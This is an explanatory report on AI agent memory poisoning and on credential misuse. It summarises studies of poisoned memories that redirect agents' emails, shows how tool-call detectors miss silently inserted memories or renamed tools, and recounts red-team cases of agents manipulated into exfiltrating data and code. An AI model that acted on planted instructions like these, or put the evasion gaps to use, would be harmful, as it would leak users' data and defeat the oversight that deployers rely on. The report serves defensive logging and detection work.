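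Software can look for stored instructions by their form. "Always recommend this company" is an order, so a reviewer can ask who had the authority to give it. A false fact is harder to detect because it has the same form as a true one. The wording of "The paper supplier's account number is now 4471" doesn't show whether it is true. Someone has to check it against a source the attacker doesn't control, for example by calling the supplier. Microsoft's search for words like "remember" would also miss it, because a purchasing assistant saves new bank details as part of its job, without being told to.

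MINJA reports a similar result for filters meant to catch harmful text. The filters failed, which the paper attributes to the attack's prompts containing plausible reasoning and seeming harmless in context. For instance, a request to use a different database is a valid task in many workplaces.

A false memory also doesn't prove there was an attack. A model can invent a fact, save it, and rely on it for months. Tracing the entry to its source may show which happened. If a false account number came from a stranger's email, there may well have been an attack, but if it appears in nothing the agent read, the agent probably made a mistake.

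### An alert based on the order of tool calls

The content of a poisoned memory can look ordinary, so a recognisable pattern in the agent's actions would help reveal the poisoning. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) tested one such pattern, in which the agent recalls something from memory and then sends an email.

The agent in Leong's main experiment has tools for saving facts, listing their names, recalling them and sending email. It first retrieves a document containing a fake compliance rule, with an instruction to save an address for outgoing mail. In a later session, it gets a routine request to send an email. If the attack works, the agent recalls the rule and sends the email to the attacker. In that session, the agent can get the address only by calling the recall tool, so the recall has to come before the email. Leong's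 detector raises an alert whenever an email follows a recall. It uses the names and times of the tool calls, but not the recalled text or the recipient.

Leong tried this on 2,520 runs, with 40 runs for each combination of nine open-weight models and seven conditions (one with no defence and six with different defences). The attack succeeded in 1,919 runs. The rule flagged 1,879 of these (98%) and wrongly flagged 40 of the other 601 (7%). Those 601 runs also had poisoned memories, but the agent had refused to follow them or a defence had stopped the attack. The 7% is therefore not a false-alarm rate for an agent doing ordinary work.

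A more elaborate classifier, which used 19 features of each session, did only slightly better. Leong found that the 2,520 sessions contained 22 distinct combinations of those features, and that a lookup table matched the classifier's score. When Leong tested the classifier on combinations missing from the training data, it did no better than always guessing that the attack had succeeded. Almost all the useful information was in the order of the recall and the email.

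That order held wherever the agent had to use a logged memory tool to get the address. A retrieval came first in all 289 successful attacks across eight sets of tests, some of which used a search tool instead of exact recall or shared documents instead of email. Many of those attacks were close variants of each other, so no single set is large enough to rule out exceptions in up to 10% of attacks.

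The table gives the main results and those of two later tests. The later tests used the classifier, but on ordinary sessions it flagged exactly those with a recall before an email, so it was effectively the same rule.

| Sessions | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Successful attacks in the main dataset | 1,879 of 1,919 |
| Poisoned sessions in which the attack failed | 40 of 601 |
| Successful attacks on GPT-4.1, memory retrieved by a logged call | 39 of 39 |
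| Successful attacks on GPT-4.1, memory inserted silently | 0 of 57 |
| Ordinary sessions, recall optional | 514 of 2,080 |
| Ordinary sessions, recall required | 1,199 of 2,080 |

### When memory arrives silently

In the test with silent insertion, the software searched a database and put the results in the model's input, and the agent had only email tools. The agent sent mail to an outside address in 57 of 60 runs, and the detector flagged none of them. Leong acknowledges that the detector's result follows from the design, since an agent without a recall tool can't leave a logged recall. The test still shows that the attack works in such a system. Leong counted an email to any unapproved address as a success, so the planted rule may not account for all 57.

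Leong also built a version of MINJA. When GPT-4.1 had to search its past cases with a tool, the poisoned case appeared in a logged result before the email in all 80 successful attacks. When the software inserted the case automatically, it appeared there in none of 141. Those 141 came from only nine distinct scenarios, one short of the minimum Leong had set in advance. Also, only the first group's prompt suggested using the search tool. Leong therefore treats the result as an indication, not confirmation.

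An attack can still leave a trace if the agent writes to memory with a logged call. In another test, the attacker's rule reached the model silently, but in 24 of 28 successful attacks the agent saved a fact before it sent the email. A detection rule that looks for a save followed by an email would catch those 24, but it also flagged 22 of 33 harmless sessions. When the software handled both writing to and reading from memory, neither detection rule caught any of 53 successful attacks.

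Silent insertion doesn't always hide the retrieval. When Leong put the rule in both the model's input and its memory, and the prompt invited the agent to consult its memory, GPT-4.1 still looked the rule up in all 108 runs.

A harness can also log its own retrievals, including those the model did not request. Leong notes that OpenTelemetry's conventions already have separate event types for memory and retrieval operations. The blind spot therefore comes from logging only what the model requests, and the company that builds or configures the harness can fix it. A model provider watching from outside cannot fix it alone, because it receives the inserted text as part of a longer prompt, perhaps with nothing to mark it as memory.

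Even a logged retrieval is useful only if the detector recognises it. In one pair of tests, the classifier missed all 51 attacks when the memory tool had an unfamiliar name, but caught 46 after Leong specified that the new tool did the same job as the old one. A software update that renames a tool could therefore disable such an alert without causing an error.

### When ordinary work has the same sequence

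People give agents memories so that the agents will look things up before acting. To find out how often these lookups would cause false alarms, Leong ran 4,160 sessions with 13 models and no attacker. The agents had harmless facts such as meeting times and deadlines in memory and were asked to email a status update to the team. The detector flagged 25% of the sessions when lookups were optional and 58% when the instructions required them. At these rates, if one session in a hundred were an attack, at least 96 of every 100 alerts would be false.

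The rate depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models usually checked their memories before sending, so the detector flagged 76% to 100% of their sessions. GPT-4.1 sent its emails without checking and triggered no alarms. But when Leong gave GPT-4.1 a search tool in place of exact recall, it searched before sending in 33 of 40 harmless sessions. A deployer could therefore test an alert, see no false alarms, and then get many after changing how the agent looks things up.

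One refinement is to raise an alert only when the email leaves the company. Leong tested this on 129 legitimate emails to clients, suppliers and auditors. A rule that required both a recall and an outside recipient still flagged 58 of them (45%). An earlier version of the paper recommended the detector as a first filter before a check on recipients. The current version withdraws that recommendation and concludes that this type of attack needs the pattern, but that the pattern is not evidence of malice.

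Some of the detector's alerts on failed attacks would be useful. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the pattern in all 20 of their attack runs but never sent anything to the attacker. The study counted these runs as failures, but the poisoned rule was still in memory, and a security team would want to find it before a different model used it.

Leong created the attack, wrote most of the test software and analysed the results, so independent replication would help. But the main difficulty is clear without any statistics: a log with only tool names shows that the agent recalled something and later sent an email, but not which fact it recalled or whether that fact influenced the email. In one experiment, 12 of 40 successful attacks included a recall, but the agents had looked up unrelated facts, and the attacker's address had reached the agents another way.

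*MEMSAD* (2026) examines the memory entries themselves, looking for anomalies in their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. In tests of three attacks against five defences, combinations of defences caught every attack without a false alarm. That is far better than anything Leong achieved with tool names, but the system needs access to the stored entries and, according to Leong, to the model's internal calculations. A deployer that rents a closed model may have access only to the entries. Success against three known attacks is also weak evidence that the system would catch a false bank account number in an otherwise normal note.

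### Logging where each memory came from

Microsoft recommends logging each time a memory is created, read, changed or deleted, with the time, the identity involved and the source. Each entry should also carry a label with its source, the identity behind it, the time and the model version. Microsoft also advises companies to track where a memory has spread and to keep enough history to investigate an incident and restore an earlier state.

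With such a log, an investigator could start from the false account number, find the session in which the assistant saved it, and then find the email. But even if the harness records a source for every entry, that source may be a group of documents. If the agent read ten emails before it made the note, the harness can record that all ten were in the model's input, but not which one the model relied on. If the entry is an automatic summary, its source is the whole session.

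Labels can also be misleading. The prompt behind a "Summarize with AI" button arrives as though the user had typed it, so a simple label would list the user as the source of the advertisement. To be accurate, the label would have to record that the text came from a link. Cryptographic signatures don't solve this problem. Leong discusses MemLineage, a system that attaches signed histories to memory entries and can detect an unsigned one. But if an attacker persuades the agent to save a false fact in the normal way, the entry has a valid signature, because the signature shows only that the agent wrote the entry, not whether it is true.

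A log of reads lets an investigator list the sessions that received a poisoned entry. Without one, the investigator would have to suspect every session after the entry appeared. The log matters most for a memory that many users share, where one false record could affect people who never saw the attacker's material. Microsoft also recommends separating memories by user, agent and customer organisation, which would shorten the list of affected sessions.

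The investigator still has to check what the agent did in each session on the list, because an agent can read a poisoned entry without following it. In Leong's version of MINJA with silent insertion, the software retrieved the poisoned case in every run, usually as the top result. The agent followed it in all 60 runs where the task was a meeting follow-up and in none of the 60 where it was a compliance report.

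That check is easier if the log keeps the contents of memory calls as well as their names. Leong repeated one of the experiments with the contents recorded and could then confirm that the agent had saved the attacker's text in all 37 successful attacks with a logged save. This is one of the few measured results on what fuller memory logs add, but Leong already knew what the attacker had planted, which a company investigating a real incident would not know.

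### Undoing a poisoned entry

Deleting a poisoned entry is enough only if the entry didn't replace a correct one and wasn't copied elsewhere. If the purchasing assistant had overwritten the supplier's real account number with the false one, deletion would leave it with no number at all. To allow recovery, the log has to keep old values, not just record that they changed. The agent may also have copied the false number into a summary or a second note, or passed it to another agent. Microsoft's advice to track where a memory has spread is meant for such copying, and it requires each copy to keep a link to the original.

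A company that doesn't know which entries are affected could restore the whole memory to a date before the attack. That would remove the false number, along with everything useful the agent had learned since. It works only if someone can date the first bad entry. Neither method reverses a payment or recalls an email. To do that, the company has to work from the list of affected sessions and contact each bank or recipient.

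Deletions need logging as well. An attacker could tell an agent to erase a note after using it, and an investigator who looked only at the current memory would find nothing. A log entry with the deleted text would preserve the evidence. But users also delete memories to remove private information, and the log would retain it. Microsoft lists this conflict between retention and privacy among the drawbacks of its recommendations, along with the volume of logs and the delay from checking memories each time the agent retrieves them.

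Microsoft expects benefits including earlier detection, less damage and faster investigations. It suggests that companies measure the share of memory operations they log with full provenance and the time they take to find and repair a corrupted memory, but it gives no results for either. In Microsoft's own system, Copilot sends records of memory operations to Purview, Microsoft's compliance product, and other software combines them with security data from elsewhere. Microsoft says this makes it possible to detect patterns of poisoning across sessions, but it doesn't say how many attacks the system has caught or how many false alarms it has raised.

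One of Microsoft's simpler recommendations is to notify users whenever an assistant saves a memory. If a user clicks a summary button and is then notified that the assistant has saved the website as a trusted source, they will still remember the click and can delete the entry at once. Notifications would be less useful for an agent that saves dozens of memories a day, because its user would soon stop reading the notifications.

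## Misused credentials and the problem of attribution

A false account number in the purchasing assistant's memory can't move money until the assistant sends a payment request with a credential that the accounting service accepts. The service may have little other information about the sender, so the type of credential largely determines what its log can show about who made the payment.

### How an agent gets and uses a credential

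Someone with authority over an account creates a credential or approves its creation, and the harness or another program stores it. When the model requests a payment, the harness sends the accounting service a request with the credential attached. The service checks that the credential is valid and covers the operation, makes the payment, and writes a log entry. The entry can include only information the service gets from the request and the credential.

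The quickest way to set this up is with an API key, a long string that an administrator generates in the accounting service and pastes into the assistant's configuration. Anyone who has the key can use it. If the company also uses it in a nightly reporting script, the service logs the script and the assistant under the same key. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, warns that people often leave API keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. A key can also leak through the agent's tools. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes a test in which the firm's consultants exploited a flaw in a chatbot's tool and recovered the key the agent used to look up sensitive service tickets.

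A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. If the assistant has its own account, the log shows which agent paid the invoice but not which employee asked it to. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a survey published in September 2026, describes a similar arrangement in Amazon Bedrock Agents, where every call can be traced to the role the agent runs under, but the role doesn't identify the person the agent is working for.

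An agent can also use an employee's session by working in a browser where the employee has signed in, or under the employee's account on a laptop. The accounting service then logs the agent's actions as the employee's. Elastic had this problem with Cursor, whose commands looked like the developers' own. According to NIST, running an agent under a user's account undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who took an action so that they can't credibly deny it. An employee could blame the assistant for a fraudulent payment they made themselves, or might be unable to prove that the assistant had been deceived into making it.

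With a delegated token, the employee's password never leaves the accounting service. Most delegated tokens use OAuth, a standard for giving one program limited access to an account on another. The assistant sends the employee to the accounting service, which lists the permissions the assistant wants. If the employee agrees, the service issues an access token that expires after a set time. It often also issues a refresh token, which the assistant's software can exchange for new access tokens without asking the employee again. The service can identify both the employee who agreed and the application that received the token, so it can log both. Auth0, which sells software to fix this problem, warns in *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation* that many audit logs nevertheless make the assistant's actions look like the user's own.

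| Credential | Typical log entry at the service | Does it identify the user? | Does it identify the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared API key | The key and the operation | No | No, if other programs use the key |
| Service account | The account and the operation | No | Yes, if only one agent uses the account |
| Borrowed user session | The user and the operation | It names the user, even if the agent acted alone | No |
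| Delegated token | The user, the operation and sometimes the application | Yes | Only if the service logs the application |

Someone who uses a stolen credential appears in the audit log under the rightful holder's name, so the service has to rely on clues such as the network address to tell them apart.

### A stolen token and a misled agent

If a thief copies the purchasing assistant's token and uses it from another computer, the accounting service may log an unfamiliar network address, a different client program, or an operation the assistant has never used. The service can raise an alert from this evidence on its own. The deployer can do the same if it receives the service's logs, and it can also look for payments that have no matching call in the harness. An agent vendor that hosts the harness could make that comparison too, if it can get the service's logs. The model provider has no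 evidence of the misuse, because the thief doesn't use the model.

Source addresses and client names do not always reveal that a credential has been stolen. If a thief runs commands on the agent's own machine, the requests come from the expected address. An agent hosted in the cloud may change addresses so often that a new one is weak evidence of theft. The sender sets the client name in each request, so a thief can copy the agent's.

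A credential used by an unfamiliar client hasn't necessarily been stolen. NIST warns that an agent may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access, which can happen without an attacker. The service would then log a new client using the credential, just as it would after a theft.

A misled agent leaves fewer clues at the service because it uses its own token from its usual machine. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a hypothetical case in which a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation includes a request to send the user's salary information to an outside address, and the assistant tries to look up the salary and email it. The email service receives a valid token and an outside recipient, so it must either block all outside email or let this message through. A check built into the email tool could enforce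 a recipient rule, but it couldn't distinguish this message from one the user had requested.

Only harness software that tracks the source of each piece of text could connect the email to the invitation. Even that would fail if a second agent on the same task called the email service by another route, so the survey also recommends a check at the service.

Whoever runs the harness is thus best placed to raise an alert about a misled agent. The model provider could also raise one, because the model's input contains the invitation and its output contains the proposed email, but the provider would have to look for such cases. The email service might notice an unusual recipient but would have no evidence that anyone had deceived the agent.

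Even checks for unusual timing can fail. In another Mandiant test, consultants used a flaw in an application's permissions to plant a prompt in another user's profile. The application's agent then emailed private data to the consultants every time that user logged in. An alert for activity at odd hours might have missed this, because each email followed a genuine login.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

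The intruder who copied Cloudflare's support cases in August 2025 also used tokens stolen from Drift, Salesloft's chatbot, against many other Salesforce customers. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The intruder used the tokens directly, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone deceived the chatbot, so a log of Drift's conversations would have been little help.

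*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is Google's account of the campaign, which began by 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. The attacker ran queries that counted a company's customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases. Other queries fetched user details and up to 10,000 support cases at a time. The attacker then searched the stolen data for more credentials, including Amazon cloud keys, passwords, and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage company.

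As at Cloudflare, the attacker deleted the query jobs, but the logs survived. Larsen and colleagues advised companies to check these logs for unusual activity by the account that Drift used, sign-ins by the Drift application, and the text of the queries. They also told customers to ask Salesforce for the attacker's exact queries, which suggests that some could not find them in their own logs.

Their list of warning signs includes 20 network addresses, 18 of them exit points for Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. A sales chatbot has little reason to connect through Tor, so an alert for Tor connections alone might have exposed much of the campaign. The list also includes four client names. "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0" would have been conspicuous, but two others belong to Python libraries that many legitimate scripts use.

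The published accounts do not show who first noticed the thefts. According to Field Effect, a security firm, Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August. The next day, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce. Larsen and colleagues say that Google, Salesforce and Salesloft notified the affected organisations, but do not say which of them discovered the thefts. Cloudflare, which had the logs, learned of the misuse only when Salesforce and Salesloft told it.

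Salesforce and Salesloft were better placed than any single customer to detect the misuse. Each customer could see only its own activity, but Salesforce could compare activity across customers and might have noticed the same Tor addresses using Drift's tokens at many of them. Salesloft knew which servers Drift ran on, so with Salesforce's logs it could have picked out requests from anywhere else.

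Even Salesloft misjudged the extent of the breach at first, indicating that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google announced that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially stolen.

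The credentials in the stolen support cases could have led to further break-ins that were harder to trace. If the attacker used an Amazon key from a support case, Amazon's log would show that key and nothing about Drift. An investigator could connect the key's use to Drift only by knowing that the key had been in the copied data.

### Mandiant's repository test

In Mandiant's repository test, the testers got a company's assistant to push sensitive code to their own GitHub account by claiming to run an authorised security test. The assistant used a token the testers had supplied, so the company could not have found a stolen credential.

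The theft involved two credentials. The assistant presumably read the code using access the company had given it, so the record would look like ordinary work for an agent that manages repositories. It sent the code out using the testers' token. GitHub would have logged someone adding code to a repository with a valid token from the repository's owner, and that record belonged to the testers' account. The company's network log might have shown only a connection to GitHub, an approved destination.

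A log of the assistant's commands would have been more useful because it could show the name of the outside account and the assistant's use of a token the company never issued. A harness that accepts only company-issued credentials could have refused the token and raised an alert. The conversation with the testers would have shown where the token came from, but a provider that read only the conversation might have believed, as the assistant did, that the test was authorised.

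According to Help Net Security, Mandiant advises defenders to collect data on agents' token use, calls between applications, access to sensitive assets and outgoing network traffic. Together, these records could link the copying of internal code to the upload that followed. In an earlier report, Mandiant suggests watching for illogical sequences, such as a database query immediately followed by a call to an outside service. But Leong's experiments with memory and email showed that ordinary work can often produce a suspicious sequence. An assistant that manages code may also push to GitHub many times a day.

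Help Net Security doesn't report whether the company logged or noticed the test, so the test doesn't show how well any detection system works.

### Separate identities and limited tokens

Companies can make these logs more informative by giving each agent its own identity. They register the agent with a named owner and a list of permitted tools, and issue it a credential that no person or other agent uses. NIST says that existing standards such as SPIFFE, which issues cryptographic identities to running software, already provide much of what companies need. The accounting service could then log "purchasing assistant 3" instead of a shared key, and the company could cut off that assistant without disrupting anything else.

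This entry still doesn't show who asked for the payment or whether someone had deceived the assistant. The name can also stay the same while the agent changes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that an agent a company approved to read calendars may later gain access to email or payments without anyone changing its code. One proposal in the survey would tie the credential to the agent's current model, instructions, tools and memory, so that any significant change would invalidate it. The log would then show which version of the agent had acted, but an agent that updates its memory all day would repeatedly need new credentials.

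A company can also issue tokens that last only a few minutes and cover a single task. A server checks the proposed action before it issues the token, and its log can include the task, the limits and the expiry time. If someone tries to use the token after it expires or for something else, the service can log the refusal. The OAuth extension Rich Authorization Requests allows more exact limits than a general permission to make payments. Connections over MCP can start with few permissions. Under the protocol's July 2026 revision, an agent that needs more can ask for them as it works, and the server can log the request.

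In the purchasing case, a token for one invoice up to a certain amount would not prevent the fraud, because the invoice was genuine. The token would also have to specify the supplier's account number. If the software took that number from the assistant's notes, the company would be authorising a payment to the attacker. The number has to come from a source the assistant can't change, such as a supplier register that staff maintain.

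Token expiry times also don't match the length of a task. An employee might cancel a payment while the assistant's token is still valid, or a long task might outlast its token. A log entry showing that a token had not expired therefore doesn't prove that the employee still wanted the work done.

Most tokens work for anyone who has a copy, but Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a secret key held by the agent's software. The software signs each request with the key, and the service rejects requests without a valid signature. A thief who has copied only the token can't use it, and the rejected attempt gives the service a strong reason to raise an alert. If Drift's tokens had worked this way and the attacker had not also obtained the keys, the tokens would have been useless outside Drift's systems. But the method doesn't protect against a misled agent, because the agent's software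 still signs its requests correctly.

### Naming both the user and the agent

A log can show that the assistant paid an invoice for a particular employee only if the token identifies both. RFC 8693, the OAuth standard for exchanging tokens, provides a way to create such a token. The assistant's software sends an authorisation server one token that represents the employee and another that represents the assistant. If the company's rules allow the assistant to act for that employee, the server issues a new token for the accounting service.

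The new token contains a subject claim, which identifies the employee, and an actor claim, which identifies the assistant. The accounting service can include both in its log entry, for example "payment by purchasing assistant 3 on behalf of employee 52". If the service logs the actor claim and employees can't get hold of the assistant's credential, investigators could tell whether the employee or the assistant made the payment, which they can't do when the assistant borrows the employee's session.

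RFC 8693 also allows the server to leave out the actor claim. The assistant then impersonates the employee, and the service can't tell them apart. A company that asks a supplier whether it uses token exchange should also ask whether the tokens name the agent and whether the receiving services log that name.

The actor claim does not show that the employee wanted this particular payment. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes proof that the holder of a key approved something from proof that a person intended the result. Existing methods can prove approval. Proving intent would require showing that the payment followed from the employee's request, but a language model connected the two and left no reliable record of how. In the purchasing case, the token would correctly identify the employee and the assistant but contain no sign of the false note.

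### Keeping credentials away from the model

A credential broker, such as Auth0's Token Vault, stores secrets and gives the agent access to them only when it needs them. When an employee first connects a service such as Google Drive, Token Vault stores the tokens. Later, the agent's software retrieves an access token from it and calls Google. Auth0 says its logs can show the original consent, each retrieval, each refresh and any change in permissions. If the agent reports reading a file in Google Drive, an investigator can look for a token retrieval at about the same time.

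The broker's log shows that the software obtained a token but not how the token was used. Someone who broke into the agent's software could copy the token after retrieval and use it until it expired. Auth0 acknowledges that Token Vault doesn't fully close the gap in the audit trail. The company recommends attaching the same identifier to the agent's run, the token retrieval and the call to the service, so that investigators can match the three logs.

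A proxy that makes calls for an agent without releasing the credential to it, as in Anthropic's Managed Agents, can log the destination and contents of each call. The agent's calls also reach the service from a fixed source, so a request using the credential from anywhere else would be suspicious. But the proxy will also carry out a misled agent's request if the company's rules permit it.

Brokers concentrate risk as well. The Drift attacker got access to so many companies because one vendor stored tokens for all of them. A broker that serves hundreds of companies would be just as attractive to a thief, and its logs might be the only record of which tokens the thief took.

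For especially risky actions, Auth0 suggests asking the user. Before exporting a customer list, for example, an agent sends a request to the user's phone and gets a token only if the user agrees. The log shows when the agent asked and whether the user approved, refused or didn't answer. A refusal followed by another attempt would be worth an alert. But NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start to approve them without reading, so a logged approval may not mean that the user read the request. It helps if the request includes the details that matter. In the purchasing case, a message with only the supplier's name and the amount would have looked correct, but a warning about a new account number might have prompted the employee to call the supplier.

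### Chains of agents

Attribution gets harder when one agent passes work to another. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a user sets a $1,500 limit and asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. The agent hands the job to a booking agent, which finds a ticket for $847 and asks a payment service to charge the user's card. With current systems, the payment service may be able to identify the booking agent and enforce a spending limit. But the token doesn't record how authority passed from the user to the booking agent or connect the charge to the request for the cheapest flight. If the user cancels halfway through, no standard mechanism withdraws the booking agent's authority to pay.

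RFC 8693 lets a token list the current actor with earlier actors nested inside it, so a log could show that the booking agent acted for the travel agent, which acted for the user. But under the standard, a service must not use the earlier actors to decide whether to allow the payment. The list is also incomplete if any agent in the chain uses its own service account instead of exchanging the token it received. Even a complete list doesn't show what each agent told the next, so it can't reveal whether an attacker altered the user's request before it reached the booking agent.

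Other designs are meant to narrow the agents' authority at each step. A macaroon is a token to which any holder can add restrictions that later holders can't remove. The travel agent could add a limit on price and destination before passing the token to the booking agent. The payment service could then log the restrictions and refuse anything outside them, but only if it could interpret them. Under a protocol called Human Delegation Provenance, each agent instead adds a signed entry to a record that begins with the user's authorisation. An investigator can check the signatures later, but a misled agent's signature would also be valid.

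The survey found evidence for most of these methods only within a single organisation. When the travel agent and the booking agent belong to different companies, each company can verify the agent it deals with directly but may have no way to check the rest of the chain. Neither has all the logs, and if one cancels an authorisation, the other may not find out.

Few companies can follow these chains even internally. The survey cites a 2026 poll by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems. According to the survey, figures from vendors and associations may reflect commercial interests, so the 28% figure is a rough indication at best.

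Restricting each token separately also does not limit what an agent can infer by combining sources. An agent with permission to read a calendar, a mailbox and a set of contacts might combine them to infer a relationship that none of them discloses on its own. Each service would log a permitted read. The survey found no mechanism that limits such inferences to what the agent's task requires.

### What remains unstandardised

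Some of the necessary standards have been published, including OAuth 2.0, token exchange and Rich Authorization Requests. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reports that OAuth 2.1, which MCP's authorisation rules depend on, was still a draft as of 16 August 2026. MCP's rules also cover only the connection between an agent's software and a tool server, not the chain of agents behind it. A draft called AIMS covers identity, delegation and audit together, but no Internet Engineering Task Force working group had adopted it by then.

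The main problem the survey identifies is that companies have no shared vocabulary for describing tasks. A token can carry detailed restrictions, but an accounting service can't enforce "pay this month's usual suppliers" unless someone has translated it into rules the service can check. If the agent's own model does the translation, an attacker who misleads the model may also be able to widen the agent's permissions. The survey also finds no standard way to ensure that every tool call passes an independent check, or to match logs across organisations. It is a narrative review that relies heavily on preprints, so it may have missed solutions that companies use privately.

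NIST has begun work on some of these problems. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to demonstrate how businesses could use existing identity standards for agents. Among other things, the project would link each action to the agent's identity and to the user who delegated the work, and track the origin of prompts and other input. An accounting company that followed such a design could trace a payment to both the employee who delegated the work and an outside email the agent had read.

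But Booth and colleagues mostly ask questions in the paper, such as what information an agent's identity should include, whether it should change with each task, and how to connect an agent's actions to a person's authorisation. They also ask how to ensure that agents log their actions and intent in a form that nobody can secretly alter. Logging intent would be especially difficult, because a misled agent may sincerely describe a fraudulent payment as routine.

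The paper leaves agents from untrusted outside sources out of the initial project because businesses have more control over their own agents and systems. That makes the project more manageable but postpones the problem of chains that cross company boundaries. For example, the project would not cover a supplier's agent that sends an invoice to the purchasing assistant.

The proposal attracted more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since published a summary of the comments and set up an online collection of resources. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as soliciting comments. The page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", instead of "AI". The centre plans to eventually publish a guide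 with working examples built from commercial products.

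## What an adequate log records and how it is protected

NIST's guide won't be ready for some time, so companies that already use agents have to decide for themselves what to log. In the case of the purchasing assistant's fraudulent payment, a good record of the payment call would let an investigator trace the missing money to the false note, and the note to the email. The record would also have to stay intact if an attacker got into the company's systems and tried to change it.

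### A record of one payment call

Suppose the assistant saved the false account number on 1 September 2026 and paid the invoice on 15 September. The table shows a possible record of the payment call, with invented values.

| Field | Sample entry | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 15 September 2026, 10:14:07 UTC | The order of events, and where to look in other logs |
| Task | Task 5081 | Which other actions belonged to the same job |
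| Call and parent | Call 9, from model response 8 | Which step led to this one |
| User | Employee 52 | Whose request the agent was working on |
| Agent | Purchasing assistant 3, harness version 4.1 | Which installation acted, and which others run the same software |
| Model | Provider's name and exact version | Whether the behaviour began with a model update |
| Tool | pay_invoice, version 2.3, with a hash | Whether someone had changed the tool |
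| Arguments proposed | Invoice 2207, £1,840, account 4471 | What the model asked for |
| Arguments sent | The same | Whether anything altered the request on its way out |
| Credential | Token record 61 | Which token to revoke, and which other calls used it |
| Policy decision | Allowed by rule 12, policy version 7 | Which checks ran, and whether the rules were too loose |
| Approval | Employee 52 at 10:14:02, after seeing the supplier and amount | Whether a person could have noticed the new account number |
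| Result | Accepted, payment reference 9313 | Which entry at the accounting service to compare |
| Inputs and memories | Invoice file 2207 and note 88, with a hash of each | What could have led the model to this account number |

An investigator starting from payment 9313 could find this record, see that employee 52 approved a request that did not display the account number, and open note 88. If the harness also logs memory writes with their sources, the investigator could trace the note to the session of 1 September and the email.

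*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a record with similar contents. It recommends logging the action the model proposed separately from the command that ran, because a faulty or hijacked harness could change an argument in between. It also recommends that each approval carry a signature tied to the particular action. Without one, an intruder could forge employee 52's approval by adding a line of text to the log.

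The credential field contains an internal number for the token, never the token itself. Otherwise, anyone who could read the log could use the token to make payments. The model field should contain the exact version, because a general name such as "latest" may refer to different models in August and September.

A hash is a short value calculated from a file or text, and in practice any change to either produces a different hash. If someone altered the payment tool without changing its version number, the hash would still reveal the alteration.

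Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's written reasoning out of the log. They argue that it varies between models and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it.

The company should also log the calls its policy refuses. The accounting service never receives those calls, so the company's own systems may contain the only evidence of them.

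The payment record alone doesn't show whether there was an attacker, so an investigator still has to check where note 88 came from.

### Correct answers without evidence

The inputs field is useful only if an investigator can work out what each reference in it means. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, tested what happens when that information is missing. In one case, an agent working with a simulated bank read a bill and then sent money to the account number in it. The researchers had asked the agent to cite its inputs, and it cited "in-3". The log contained the bill, but only a separate table showed that "in-3" referred to it.

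The researchers gave 64 cases, without the table, to two language models acting as investigators, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna. In 28 cases, the only justified answer was that the evidence did not settle which record the agent had cited. Sonnet gave a definite answer in 26 of these, and 22 of those answers matched the complete record. Luna gave 21 definite answers, and 12 matched. An evaluation that counted only correct answers would have credited both models for guessing.

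Guessing the most plausible source usually works in ordinary cases, but an attacker can benefit from that guess. In the purchasing case, an investigator without proper references would probably assume that the account number came from the invoice, when it came from note 88.

When the researchers supplied the table, Sonnet gave a correct and supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases, and Luna did so in 21. But each model still got 15 of all 64 cases wrong. A simple program that searched for the account number and looked up each label made no mistakes, so a company would do better to use a program for this step and check any model's description of an incident against the program's output.

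Yun and colleagues removed the tables for their study, so it does not show how often real logs lack them. The study also covers only what an agent cited, which may differ from what influenced the agent.

In the sample record, "note 88" has to link to a stored copy of the note as it was on 15 September. If the assistant later edits the note and the company has kept only the hash, an investigator can tell that the text has changed but can't recover the old version. The company also has to preserve these links when it exports part of the log for an outside investigator.

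### Three places to capture the call

Only the harness can easily produce the whole sample record, because it handles both the model's input and its tool calls. But an attacker who can run commands through the agent may also be able to edit the harness's log. A malfunctioning harness may also write a false record without any attacker.

A company can also log calls at a tool gateway, a proxy like the one in Anthropic's Managed Agents. The gateway can record each policy decision, what it sent and what came back. It can run under an account that the agent has no access to, so controlling the agent isn't enough to let an attacker rewrite the gateway's log.

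The gateway doesn't receive the email or the note, so it can't log them unless the harness sends references to them with the call. It also can't log calls that bypass it. An assistant that can run shell commands may be able to contact the accounting service directly, unless the company's network blocks every route except the gateway. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own system and suggest, as future work, running the gateway on hardware that can prove which software it is running.

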